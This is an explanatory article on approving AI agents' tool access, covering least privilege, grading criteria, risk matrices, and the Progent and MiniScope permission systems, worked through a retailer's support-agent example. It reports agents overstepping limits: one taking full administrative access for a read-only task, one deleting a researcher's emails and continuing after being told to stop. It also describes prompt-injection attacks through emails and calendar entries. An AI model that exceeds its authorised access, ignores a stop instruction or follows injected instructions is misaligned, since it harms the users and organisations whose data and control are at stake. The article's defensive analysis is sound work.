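# Deciding whether an AI agent may use a tool: rules, structured judgement, multi-criteria scoring and expert panels

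## What an approval decides, and four ways to make it

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions to complete a task. It acts through tools, which are operations it can call, such as reading a record, sending an email or paying a refund. Someone has to decide which tools it may use and within what limits. IT departments have made similar decisions about staff accounts for decades, but an agent chooses its own steps, so nobody can list beforehand exactly what access it will need.

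In a small incident at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control over the entire account. An automated reviewer, which checks Claude's actions before they run, caught the mismatch and blocked the action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an August announcement promoting this reviewer, describes the incident but gives no count of how often such things happen. This vendor's anecdote is still useful because the request was reasonable and Anthropic mentions no attacker, yet the agent chose far more access than the task needed. An action outside what the user asked for or authorised is called overreach.

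### Agents, tools and hostile emails

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), by six cyber agencies from five countries, distinguishes agents from ordinary chatbots. Generative AI produces text or images for a person to use. Agentic AI connects the same kind of model to other software, so that it can plan and act without a person at each step. For example, an agent can pay a refund, where a chatbot would only draft the letter about it. CISA (2026), the American agency in the group, listed privilege escalation among the new risks when it announced the guidance, and the billing case is a clear example.

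Agents commonly connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The application that runs the agent sends a "tools/list" message to a server, which is the program offering the tools. The server replies with a list that gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of the inputs it expects. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, and the application sends a "tools/call" message. The result then enters the text the model works from, where it can influence whatever the agent does next.

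According to the current Model Context Protocol specification, *Tools* (2026), there "should" always be a human who can deny a tool call. In a technical standard, "should" marks a recommendation, and the specification lets each product decide how to involve the user. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the research, explain that a tool list shows what an agent can call, but the agent may call a tool only if its use is authorised.

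Under least privilege, an old security principle, a reviewer authorises only the access that a task needs. This is harder to apply to agents than it sounds. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable at the start. Zhou and Zhang add that a plan may need permissions that the task doesn't. Suppose an agent must write a report from some approved records. It could process them on the spot, or it could fetch a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may not work without every permission it includes, but the agent could still write the report without using that plan. A reviewer who sees only the second plan will wrongly conclude that the task requires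 those permissions.

Least privilege matters more because agents read things that strangers have written. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, hoping the agent will follow them as if they came from its user. The cyber agencies give the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an inbox is an awkward case, because the agent needs permission to read it and the messages may be hostile. If an injection succeeds, the attacker can use whatever tools the agent holds, so a narrow grant limits the damage even when every other defence fails.

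### Connecting a tool, granting it, approving a call

People who say that they have "approved" a tool may mean any of three things.

They may have connected it, so that the agent can reach the service. This is mostly an administrator's decision. Anthropic's course for administrators describes three gates: an owner makes the connection available to the organisation, an owner includes it in a group's role, and the member links their own account. If any gate is shut, the agent cannot reach the data.

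Or they may have made a grant, a standing permission to use the tool within stated limits. Claude administrators can set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and individual users cannot override the setting. Anthropic's help pages give the example of letting Claude search and summarise email but not send it. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes a similar range for ChatGPT, from asking before every read to performing all available actions without asking. The standard workspace-wide setting leaves out the most permissive option.

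Users also make grants, sometimes with a single click. A person who selects "don't ask again" approves the current action and all later ones of that kind. Anthropic reports that 62% of users of Claude Code, its programming agent, have either done this for shell commands or used the mode that bypasses permission checks.

Finally, they may have approved a call, meaning one use of the tool. Here the decision belongs to the user at the keyboard or, increasingly, to an automated reviewer. In Claude Code's automatic mode a separate classifier examines each call; if it blocks three in a row, or twenty in a session, the product goes back to asking the human. (Humans asked in this way say yes 97% of the time, which may reflect harmless requests, inattention or both.)

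The three are easy to confuse in practice. Most applications that use MCP treat installing a server as the sign that the user trusts it, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), a blog post on how tools describe their own risks. The decision to connect is then treated as a decision to grant. OpenAI's controls can cause a subtler confusion. An administrator who selects "Disable new actions" blocks only actions that the app's maker introduces later, and actions that are already enabled stay enabled.

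In the billing case, the reviewer was deciding about a single call. Presumably someone had earlier granted Claude the ability to assign cloud roles, including the most powerful one. A narrower grant would have stopped the attempt without a reviewer. The main reason to spend more effort on grants than on calls is that one grant covers every later call within it, and the person making it usually has time to think, unlike someone in the middle of a task.

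### Why the reasons conflict and the facts are rough

Deciding whether to grant an agent a tool is hard because the property that makes a tool useful often also makes it dangerous. The more data an agent can reach, the more questions it can answer and the more it can leak. Anthropic's course describes a connection's reach as "the value and the risk at once". It recommends that most organisations start with read-only access and add write access once a group's work has shown the need and the person who owns the data risk has signed off.

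Least privilege raises the same conflict. MeriTalk (2026) reported that Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a Washington conference in October 2026 that he would not want to give an agent his own privileges. Yet Claude's connections inherit the permissions of the member who links the account. This is convenient, and it stops the agent from seeing files that the member cannot see. But an agent working for a senior manager starts with that manager's access unless somebody restricts it.

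Speed also conflicts with scrutiny. At the same conference, Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection insisted that a human must always be in the loop. Rojas doubted that his department could afford this, given cutbacks and limited contract support, and preferred to restrict agents' privileges and monitor them continuously. Both positions make sense, but they risk different errors. An organisation that favours speed should expect more false approvals (requests it should have refused), while one that favours scrutiny should expect more false refusals (requests it should have approved).

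Good data could settle some of these disputes, but there is little for most tools. Many are very new. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, so even the oldest had existed for less than a year and a half when the count ended. That is little time to build up a record of incidents, so a lack of recorded incidents is weak evidence that a new tool is safe.

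The best information available about a tool is often its own description, which the supplier wrote. MCP lets a server attach four yes/no hints to each tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it interacts with the outside world. Many servers omit the hints. Applications should then assume the worst under the standard, but not all do. A server can also label a tool read-only and then delete files when the tool is called. The maintainers of MCP say applications should not rely on hints from untrusted servers.

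A reviewer usually ends up with grades, which are coarse ratings such as "low" and "high", or 1, 2 and 3 with 3 as the best. The reviewer gives one grade for each criterion, a single consideration such as reversibility. These grades form an ordinal scale, which gives their order but not the distance between them. Suppose a 3 for reversibility means that staff can undo the action in a minute, a 2 that it takes them a day, and a 1 that nobody can undo it at all. Going from 3 to 2 adds about a day of work, while going from 2 to 1 makes the action permanent, yet each is a drop of one point.

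The other important idea is compensation, where a good grade on one criterion makes up for a bad grade on another. Someone looking for a flat compensates when they accept a longer commute in exchange for a lower rent. The same person might refuse any flat without heating, however cheap. For an agent's tools, much depends on which bad grades can be compensated for and which rule a tool out.

### Four methods

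Fixed rules decide requests by conditions written in advance. The MCP maintainers mention two rules an organisation might adopt: no destructive tool without approval, and no tool that reaches the outside world in a session that has already accessed private data. A rule may be a hard limit, which blocks a request whatever its other merits. For example, Anthropic built its automated reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that must leave automatic mode or run the command themselves.

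In structured judgement, a reviewer still uses their own judgement but follows a set order. They grade each criterion separately and note the evidence for each grade before forming an overall verdict.

Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a family of formal methods that combine grades on several criteria into a choice, a ranking or a classification. The most familiar method multiplies each grade by its criterion's weight and adds the results. Other methods, such as outranking, do not add the grades. Outranking tests whether enough criteria favour one option over another, and it can let a single very bad grade block the result, a hard limit called a veto.

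In an expert panel, several people with expertise in different areas, such as security, customer service and data protection law, assess the same request. They typically grade it on their own, compare their answers and reasons, and grade it again before someone combines the results.

The evidence for these methods is uneven. Studies of agents' permissions date mostly from 2025 and 2026. Much of the research on structured judgement, scoring and panels is older and comes from medicine, risk analysis and decision analysis, so applying it to agents requires an extra inference.

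### The retailer's support agent

One invented case can go through all four methods. A retailer runs a support agent that reads the emails customers send in. To deal with what it finds there, it asks for four tools:

1. lookup of one order
2. refunds up to 100 euros
3. email to any address
4. read-only queries on the whole customer database

Each request has an honest reason behind it. A customer wants to know where a parcel is, or wants a refund because it arrived broken. The agent needs to message the courier. Someone has forgotten their order number, and the agent could find it by searching for their name. Like the request for billing access, none of these suggests bad intent.

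Sorting the list by whether a tool reads or writes misses some of the risk, because "read-only" describes only what the tool can change. A query of the whole database exposes every customer's data without changing any of it. Anthropic's course treats read access as the lower risk, which would put the order lookup and the database queries on the safer side, and refunds and email on the other.

The risk of each request also depends on the others. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, uses the name "lethal trifecta" for a combination that makes data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Researchers have demonstrated such an attack with a malicious calendar entry, a tool for reading the calendar and another for running code. The retailer's agent is already exposed to untrusted content, because anyone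 can write to customer support. The database queries would give it private data in bulk, and email to any address would let it send that data out. Even the order lookup supplies some private data, one order at a time. The MCP maintainers say that a tool for searching emails is neither safe nor dangerous on its own. The same is true of the tools requested here, so the retailer will have to consider what else the agent can do when it grades each request.

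## Describing a request with coarse information

Before grading a tool, reviewers should write down what it does. Otherwise two of them can argue about an email tool for an hour before noticing that one had in mind a tool that only replies to customers. A useful record covers the task, the type of action, the data the tool reaches, whether staff can reverse its effects, whether it reaches outside the organisation, whether the agent reads untrusted content, and who supplied the tool. Beside each entry goes the evidence for it. The retailer's record for the refund tool might look like this:

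| Entry | Refund tool | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Repay customers whose goods arrived broken | Support manager's request |
| Action type | Spends money, up to 100 euros a call; daily total not known | Settings in the payment system |
| Data reached | One order and its payment reference | Tool's input specification |
| Reversibility | Staff can usually recover a mistaken refund, with about a day's work | Finance team |
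| Reach outside | Pays only the card used for the order | Supplier's documentation and a test payment |
| Untrusted content | Agent reads customers' emails, including their claims of damage | Agent's configuration |
| Supplier | Payment company, version 3.2 | Contract |

The evidence for an entry can matter more than the entry itself. An agent cannot exceed a refund limit of 100 euros if the payment system rejects anything higher, but it may exceed the limit if it is only a sentence in the agent's instructions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and continued when she told it to stop.

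The record needs a version number because tools change after someone approves them. An agent with permission to read a calendar may later gain access to email or payments without any change to its code, so Surapani and colleagues recommend a new approval whenever somebody adds a tool or changes its specification. They also recommend that organisations list the other tools an agent can call and the data sources that can influence it. Even if each tool is harmless by itself, an assistant that sees a person's calendar, location, email and contacts may work out relationships that none of the four reveals alone.

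### Three published sets of criteria

Researchers disagree about which of these facts should count in a decision. Yan uses three dimensions. The first is the type of action, such as reading, deleting, sending or spending, and a tool can have more than one type. The second is whether the tool handles sensitive data, which Yan divides into health, credentials or identity, finance, location and personal communications. The third, externality, is whether the action affects only the user's own environment or also other people, money or the physical world. Yan separates action from data because a mild action can involve sensitive data, as when an agent reads a bank record.

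Surapani and colleagues list five types of risk. Action risk and resource risk resemble Yan's first two dimensions. Context risk is the chance that untrusted content has influenced the agent. Delegation risk concerns whether anyone can trace the permission to a person and whether it has expired. Behavioural risk covers departures from the agent's normal pattern, such as an odd destination or an unusual volume of calls. They designed the list for scoring a call just before it runs. Someone deciding whether to grant permission can predict that a support agent will read hostile emails, but has no behaviour to inspect yet.

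The third set comes from people who use agents. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 98.1% were more willing to grant access if it was read-only, 81.3% if it had clear bounds, and 57.0% if they trusted the tool or its vendor. Most were less likely to allow deletion (69.2%) or a request that did not match the task (67.3%).

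However, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Both this answer and the 98.1% apply to read-only queries on a customer database, so a reviewer who asks only one of the two questions could approve or refuse the same tool, depending on which one they ask.

| | Yan | Surapani and colleagues | Salerno and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the task | – | – | Mismatch lowers willingness |
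| Action | Ten or so types | Action risk | Reading, writing, deletion |
| Data | Five sensitive kinds | Resource risk | Sensitive or personal data |
| Reversibility | Only through "delete" | Only through "delete" | Backups and version control |
| Reach outside | Externality | Odd destinations, other organisations | Access beyond the working folder |
| Untrusted content | – | Context risk | – |
| Supplier | – | – | Trust in tool or vendor |

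There is little evidence that using any of these lists leads to good approvals. Surapani and colleagues did not test theirs. The researchers who ran the survey found respondents through contacts and social media, and the respondents were mostly thinking of programming agents. The factors that were popular with them also may not predict harm. Yan tested rules based on similar categories in a study of 113 people. The 35 who set such rules blocked less overreach than the 34 who decided on each action separately. The lists are still useful for checking that a reviewer hasn't forgotten something.

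### Counting each fact once

A reviewer who combined the three lists would count some facts several times. For example, a tool that deletes files would lose marks three times, because Yan lists deletion as an action type, Surapani and colleagues list it as an action risk, and it also lowers the tool's reversibility.

Two criteria are distinct enough to grade separately if one tool does well on the first and badly on the second, and another tool does the reverse. Data and reach pass this test. A database query can expose a great deal of data inside the company, while a tool that posts the shop's opening hours online reaches everyone and exposes nothing private. Deletion and reversibility overlap too much to grade separately. Reversibility is the better one to keep because it takes account of backups. One practitioner in the interviews relied on backups and version control to keep actions reversible.

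This leaves the retailer with three risk criteria: reversibility, data and reach. The type of action stays in the record but is not a separate criterion, because reversibility and reach already cover its consequences. The supplier's reputation affects how far to believe the other entries, so it belongs with the evidence. Untrusted content matters a great deal, but all four tools would serve the same agent reading the same emails, so they would all receive the same grade and it would not help to choose between them.

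The fourth criterion, need, is the only one that measures benefit. Reviewers should grade it separately from the risks, because an agent's need for a tool does not make the tool safer. Yan gives the example of an agent paying for an airport ride that its user requested. The task requires the payment, but the user may still want the agent to ask first.

A reviewer also should not judge need by what the tool requests. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a malicious or faulty travel tool could tell an agent to include passport numbers when booking domestic flights, even though the booking does not need them. The practitioners' complaint about requests that do not match the task similarly mixes two issues. A mismatch means that the tool offers little benefit, and it may also be a sign that something has gone wrong. The grade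 for need should reflect only the low benefit, while the possible fault is a reason to investigate.

### How reliably people and models label tools

Yan's study suggests that two competent people who read the same tool description will usually record the same facts. Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers and selected 120 for labelling, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people independently labelled each selected tool. Their agreement was 0.88 for action type and 0.89 for data sensitivity and externality, on measures where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

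A language model did less well. Yan used 20 of the labelled tools to refine the model's instructions and tested it on the other 100. The model chose exactly the same set of action labels as the people for 69.0% of these tools, and the same main action, regardless of secondary labels, for 90.0%. It matched the people on data sensitivity for 77.8% of tools and on externality for 86.9%. Searching for action words in the tools' names and descriptions did worse, finding the main action for 78.3% of all 120 tools and the exact set of labels for 43.3%.

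To see how much these errors matter, Yan simulated a ban on each type of action. With the model's labels, the bans let through 14% of the tools they should have stopped and blocked 4% of those they should have allowed. Sending low-confidence cases to a person reduced the misses only to 11%, because some of the wrong labels had high confidence. It also raised the share of unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%.

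Yan also ran the model ten times on each of ten difficult tools and ten clear ones. The model gave the clear tools the same labels every time, but it gave five of the difficult ones different action labels from run to run. Running the model several times could therefore be an easy way to find the tools that a person should look at.

These results are encouraging for filling in a record, but they cover only kinds of action and data. The three people did not grade anything from 1 to 3, and they could agree that a tool sends email but still disagree about how bad that is.

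### When the description is wrong

The people who labelled the tools in Yan's study saw only each tool's name, description and input specification. They did not run the tools or read their code, so if a supplier describes a tool wrongly, three careful readers will agree on the wrong label.

Surapani and colleagues describe three ways this can happen. A malicious supplier may write a description that encourages the agent to misuse the tool or send data to an attacker. An honest supplier may leave out important details, as with a "send message" tool whose specification puts no limit on who can receive the messages. And the software may change while its description stays the same. They also point to research systems that check a tool's code, or records of its use, before deciding what the agent may do with it. The retailer can more simply run any tool it is worried about on a test account and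 see what changes.

MCP's yes/no hints also come from the tool's supplier, so they are most useful when the company supplies the tool itself. According to Model Context Protocol, a company can base its policy on hints from its own internal servers. An outside supplier's hint that a tool is destructive is probably more believable than a hint that it only reads, since a supplier gains little by making its tool look dangerous.

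Even when they are accurate, the four hints don't cover whether a tool reads private data, though developers have proposed additions that would. The meaning of the hint about the outside world can also vary, since "outside" may begin at the edge of the company network for one server and at the edge of the local computer for another. In March 2026, the maintainers noted that no MCP application displayed the hints in its approval prompts, so a reviewer who wanted them had to look them up.

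### What coarse grades lose

Even when the record is accurate, the reviewer loses information by turning it into grades. The best-known analysis of this loss comes from risk management. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the tables that many organisations use to turn two grades, one for a harm's likelihood and one for its severity, into a priority, typically green, yellow or red. Cox argues mathematically, taking the true size of a risk to be its probability multiplied by its impact.

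Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, explains the three conditions that Cox thinks a matrix should meet:

1. **Weak consistency.** Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
2. **Betweenness.** A risk that grows steadily in both probability and impact does not jump from green to red without passing through another colour.
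3. **Consistent colouring.** Equal risks get the same colour, at least where red and green are concerned.

The third condition applies only to red and green cells because no grid can satisfy it completely. A line through all risks of equal size curves downwards across the grid, while the borders of the cells are straight. For the same reason, a red cell cannot share an edge with a green one. The curve through the middle of that edge would have some green points above it and some red points below it, so some green risks would be larger than some red ones.

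These modest conditions allow only one way to colour a three-by-three matrix with three colours. Every cell with the lowest grade for either probability or impact is green, the cell with the highest grade for both is red, and the remaining three cells are yellow. Even this matrix can rank risks wrongly. If both scales run from 0 to 1 and are divided into equal thirds, a risk with a probability of 0.3 and an impact of 0.95 has a size of 0.285 and is green. A risk with 0.35 for both has a size of about 0.12 and is yellow, though it is less than half as large.

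Risk matrices perform worse when the likely harms are mild and the severe ones are rare. In a two-by-two matrix that divides each scale at 0.5, a risk with a probability of 0.4 and an impact of 0.35 is rated low because both grades are low, and its size is 0.14. A risk with a probability of 0.7 and an impact of 0.05 is rated medium, although its size is only 0.035. If probability and impact always add up to 0.75, as in these examples, every risk rated low is larger than every risk rated medium, so tossing a coin would give a better ranking. Cox calls such matrices "worse than useless". Agents' tools may well follow this pattern, with small errors every day and a mass leak very rarely.

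Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and that different people may give the same risk opposite ratings.

Defenders of risk matrices mostly reply that people use them for other purposes. Julian Talbot (2018), a practitioner, writes that a matrix promotes discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating, and keeps a workshop on track. He also objects that critics study matrices in isolation from the information people put into them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends the matrix as a screening tool for deciding which issues to treat first. These are good reasons to organise a meeting around a matrix, but they give less support for using its rating to make the decision.

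Glen Alleman, who worked on crewed spaceflight, raises a different objection in the comments under the blog post. He argues that nobody should multiply probability by impact, because both are uncertain and a single number cannot represent either. His programme instead defined each of its five levels in specific engineering terms. The blog's author agrees in principle, but replies that many organisations do multiply the two, and that Cox's conditions apply to them.

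Cox's theorem does not apply directly to grading tools, because the retailer's criteria do not include probability and nobody has multiplied any grades yet. Turning grades into numbers causes further problems. But the retailer's grades will also hide large differences within a single level, and reviewers may interpret the levels differently. Alleman's solution, a written definition for every level, helps reviewers interpret them consistently.

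For the first, it helps to show how far apart the levels are. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two online experiments with 2,699 people in total. People understood the matrix better with labels such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 than with 1 to 5 when each level of likelihood was five times the one below. The retailer has no such figures for most of its criteria, but it can write "1 (all customers)" instead of just "1".

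### "Low" and "not known"

A grade of 1 should mean that somebody has found out something bad. If nobody has found out anything, the entry should be "not known". A 1 for reversibility is a reason to refuse or limit the tool, whereas "not known" is a reason to ask the supplier or run a test.

A retailer that has to decide immediately can treat "not known" as a 1, much as MCP applications should assume the worst about a tool without hints. The record should still say "not known", since a ten-minute test might change the grade. Recording a 2 as a compromise is worse, because later readers will think someone checked.

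When reviewers use a model to fill in the record, its confidence scores may not reliably show which labels are uncertain. In Yan's test, the system referred a tool to a person if the model's confidence fell below 0.6. This happened for only 3 of the 120 tools, although the model's labels for several of the difficult tools changed between repeated runs.

The refund record has a gap of this kind. The limit of 100 euros applies to each call, but nobody has established how many refunds the agent could pay in a day. An agent that fell for a fraud a hundred times could pay out 10,000 euros without exceeding its limit.

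### Grading the retailer's four requests

The retailer defines its grades before using them:

| Criterion | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | The agent cannot do its job without this kind of tool | A person or a slower route could do the work | The job hardly changes without it |
| Reversibility | Nothing to undo, or staff can undo it in a minute | Staff can usually undo it, with about a day's work | Nobody can undo it |
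| Data | No personal data | One customer's ordinary details at a time | Many customers' data, or sensitive data |
| Reach | Effects stay inside the company | Effects go outside, to a known recipient | Effects can go to anyone |

It then grades each tool on its own:

| Request | Need | Reversibility | Data | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup of one order | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Refunds up to 100 euros | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
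| Email to any address | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Read-only queries on the whole database | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The order lookup is the easiest case. The agent needs it to tell a customer where a parcel is, and the lookup changes nothing. It gets a 2 for data because it shows one customer's name and address. It gets a 3 for reach, assuming the retailer has already agreed with its model supplier on how to handle customer data. That agreement matters because a model running on another company's computers receives whatever the agent reads.

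Refunds score 2 on every criterion. The agent could prepare a refund for a colleague to pay, so the tool is useful but not essential. Staff can usually recover a mistaken payment, though a customer may resist. The tool handles one customer's payment at a time and sends the money outside the company, but only to the card used for the order. The 2 for reversibility assumes there are few refunds, so the retailer should find out the daily total before relying on that score.

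Email gets a 3 for need because the agent cannot answer anyone without it. A strict reviewer could fairly argue for limiting it to customers and couriers, but the agent would still need email. Reversibility is 1 because nobody can recall a message once a stranger has read it, and reach is 1 because the recipient can be anyone. Data gets a 2 on the assumption that the agent is sending an ordinary message about one customer's order and cannot access the whole database.

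The database queries get a 2 for need because the agent can ask a customer to find the order number or pass the search to a colleague. They get a 1 for data because they reach every customer's records. They get a 3 for reversibility because reading the database changes nothing that would need restoring, although leaked data can't be made private again. To avoid counting the same harm twice, the retailer counts what the tool itself changes under reversibility and how much it could disclose under data. As a result, the database queries and the order lookup have the same grades for reversibility and reach, and the difference between exposing one customer's address and exposing everybody's is a single step in the data grade, from 2 to 1.

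## Deciding by fixed rules

The retailer now has four grades for each tool and needs a way to turn them into a decision. The most direct way is to apply fixed rules. Two reviewers who agree on the facts will then always reach the same decision, and an auditor can later look up the rule behind it. Whoever writes the rules still has to make the difficult judgement, but makes it before seeing the request.

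### Allow, ask and deny

Rules for agents usually have one of three outcomes. An allow rule lets the agent go ahead, a deny rule blocks it, and an ask rule passes the decision to a person. The retailer might allow order lookups, require a person to approve refunds, and block the deletion of customer accounts.

No list of rules covers everything, so someone must also decide what happens when no rule matches a tool call. Under refusal by default, the software blocks the call. This is the safer choice for agents because suppliers keep adding tools. If a supplier added an "export all customers" tool, the agent couldn't use it until someone wrote a rule allowing it.

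Rules can also contradict each other. Suppose one rule allows the agent to send emails and another denies any email that contains a payment reference. A cautious system applies the most restrictive rule, so deny overrides ask, and ask overrides allow. The order of the rules then makes no difference, whereas in a system that applies the first matching rule, someone who reorders the file while tidying it could accidentally change what the agent may do. The drawback is that a separate allow rule can't create an exception to a deny rule. If a retailer denies all outgoing email and then allows email to couriers, email to couriers is still denied. The retailer has to rewrite the deny rule to cover everyone except couriers.

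Rules also differ in what they depend on. Surapani and colleagues explain that role-based access control attaches permissions to a role, while attribute-based access control considers the properties of the requester, the resource, the action and the circumstances. For example, a role-based rule might let every support agent look up orders, but an attribute-based rule might let the agent look up an order only if it belongs to the customer who wrote the email.

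Roles are easier to list and check, and Microsoft (2026) warns that agents without narrow roles may reach data they were not meant to have. But a role has to include every tool that any of its tasks might need. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan objects that the agent then holds all those tools during every task. Noyan's design uses the role only as an upper limit on the agent's permissions. A classifier takes the current task into account, and further rules prohibit certain combinations of permissions.

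Whichever kind of rule an organisation chooses, software has to apply it to every call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, a 2026 audit of agent frameworks, found that the frameworks limit which tools an agent can see but do not, by default, check whether it may make a particular call. Without that check, a support agent that can see the refund tool could refund anyone. The agent's own choice of tools is a poor substitute for the check. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

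### How Progent checks a call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids a named tool and can set conditions on its arguments, the inputs the agent fills in. For example, the retailer could allow calls to the refund tool that return at most 100 euros to the card used for the order.

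When the agent makes a call, Progent does the following:

1. It picks out the rules for that tool.
2. It puts the forbid rules ahead of the allow rules.
3. It goes down the list to the first rule whose conditions the call meets, and blocks or allows the call accordingly.
4. If the call meets the conditions of no rule, it blocks the call.

A call goes ahead only if it matches at least one allow rule and no forbid rule. The check doesn't use a language model, so hostile text in an email cannot influence it. When Progent blocks a call, by default it returns an error message with the reason and an instruction to try something else, so the task can continue.

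The harder problem is where the rules come from, because an agent's tasks vary and nobody can write a separate list for each one. Progent has a language model write the first rules from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email:

1. The first rules allow only a search for that email.
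2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes rules that let the agent read emails, look up the account and send Slack messages. These rules add permissions, so they need approval.
3. The agent finds the user's Slack name. The model proposes allowing messages to that name only. This removes permissions, so Progent applies it automatically.
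4. One of the recent emails contains a prompt injection that tells the agent to forward the inbox to an attacker. The model may fall for it and propose a rule that lets the agent send emails, but this would add a permission, and the approver can refuse. Progent then blocks the email, and the agent posts its summary as planned.

Progent compares the calls that the old and new rules allow to tell whether a change adds permissions or restricts them. It automatically replaces rules P with new rules P′ only if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A gives the set of calls that a set of rules allows. In other words, the old rules must already allow every call that the new ones allow. Progent checks this with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a group of logical conditions can all be true together. The solver searches for a call that only the new rules allow.

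Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections in tasks such as banking or managing emails. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agents completed about as many of their legitimate tasks as before. In this test, the researchers approved every added permission automatically, to imitate a careless user. Most of the protection came from the narrow rules that the model wrote at the start, using a request that no attacker had touched. Without any updates, these rules reduced the share of successful attacks to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first rules and every addition, no attacks succeeded. Such review may be practical, because only 6% of the proposed changes added permissions.

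Checking the arguments in tool calls also helped. A simpler defence, which removed tools that the task did not seem to need, let more attacks through and stopped more legitimate work, because it could only allow or block each tool entirely.

The main tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may need Progent less. With Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it.

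*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete rules, and that hostile text could cause an update to loosen them. The approval step guards against such updates if the approver pays attention, but the software cannot check whether the original rules set the right limits. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the rules, such as one that persuades an agent to buy the attacker's product from among several valid options. The retailer's refund tool has a similar weakness. Progent's conditions apply to the arguments of one call, so they would not limit the daily refund total either.

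### How MiniScope looks for the smallest permission

Organisations often have to choose from the permissions that an outside service offers. Google Calendar, for example, offers 17 scopes, each of which lets another program perform a group of operations. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding the smallest set of scopes that is enough for an agent's plan.

MiniScope first lists the operations each scope allows, using the service's public documentation. If one scope allows all of another's operations and more, MiniScope treats it as more sensitive. The scopes' names are a poor guide to their sensitivity. In Google Calendar, for example, "events.readonly" sounds broader than "events.public.readonly" but allows fewer operations.

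The agent then submits its plan. An obvious approach would be to choose the narrowest scope for each operation in the plan, but this can grant too much, because many operations belong to several scopes. Suppose an agent needs to perform operations A and B, and the service offers three scopes:

| Scope | Operations |
|---|---|
| Red | A and two others |
| Blue | B and two others |
| Green | A, B and two others |

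Red is the narrowest scope for A and blue is the narrowest for B. Together they allow six operations, if none of the extra ones overlap. Green is broader than either one alone but allows only four operations.

MiniScope avoids this mistake by comparing whole sets of scopes. It gives each scope *v* a cost, which is the number of operations the scope allows, and a variable *x*ᵥ, which is 1 if the set includes the scope and 0 if it doesn't. It then minimises the total

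Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

on the condition that the chosen scopes cover every operation in the plan. This is an integer linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. These ones are small, and MiniScope added only 1–6% to the time that tasks took. If the agent needs new permissions, the user can allow them once, for the session or permanently, or refuse.

Zhu and colleagues also used the method to examine connections that ChatGPT and Claude offered to outside services, and found that six requested more permissions than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested scopes that covered 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. ChatGPT presented the connection as read-only, but its permissions allowed it to change and delete emails, so a retailer that trusted the description would have approved a much more dangerous tool than it realised.

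MiniScope's definition of "smallest" is questionable, though. It counts operations, so it would choose a scope with five ways of deleting things over one with six ways of reading them. Developers can weight operations differently, but then they must decide how many reads are as bad as one deletion. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the best answer is unique. One scope might let an agent read every calendar, and another might let it edit a single calendar. If either is enough for the task, neither is smaller, and the choice depends on which risk matters more.

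MiniScope also works out what the agent's plan needs. Zhou and Zhang warned that a plan may need more than the task does, and the user has to notice any excess when approving the request.

### A table for conflicting grades

Progent and MiniScope help keep permissions narrow, but neither determines whether the retailer should accept a tool that is very useful but whose actions are hard to undo. To decide this, the retailer can write a decision table in which each row gives the outcome for one combination of grades. Four criteria with three grades each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 rows.

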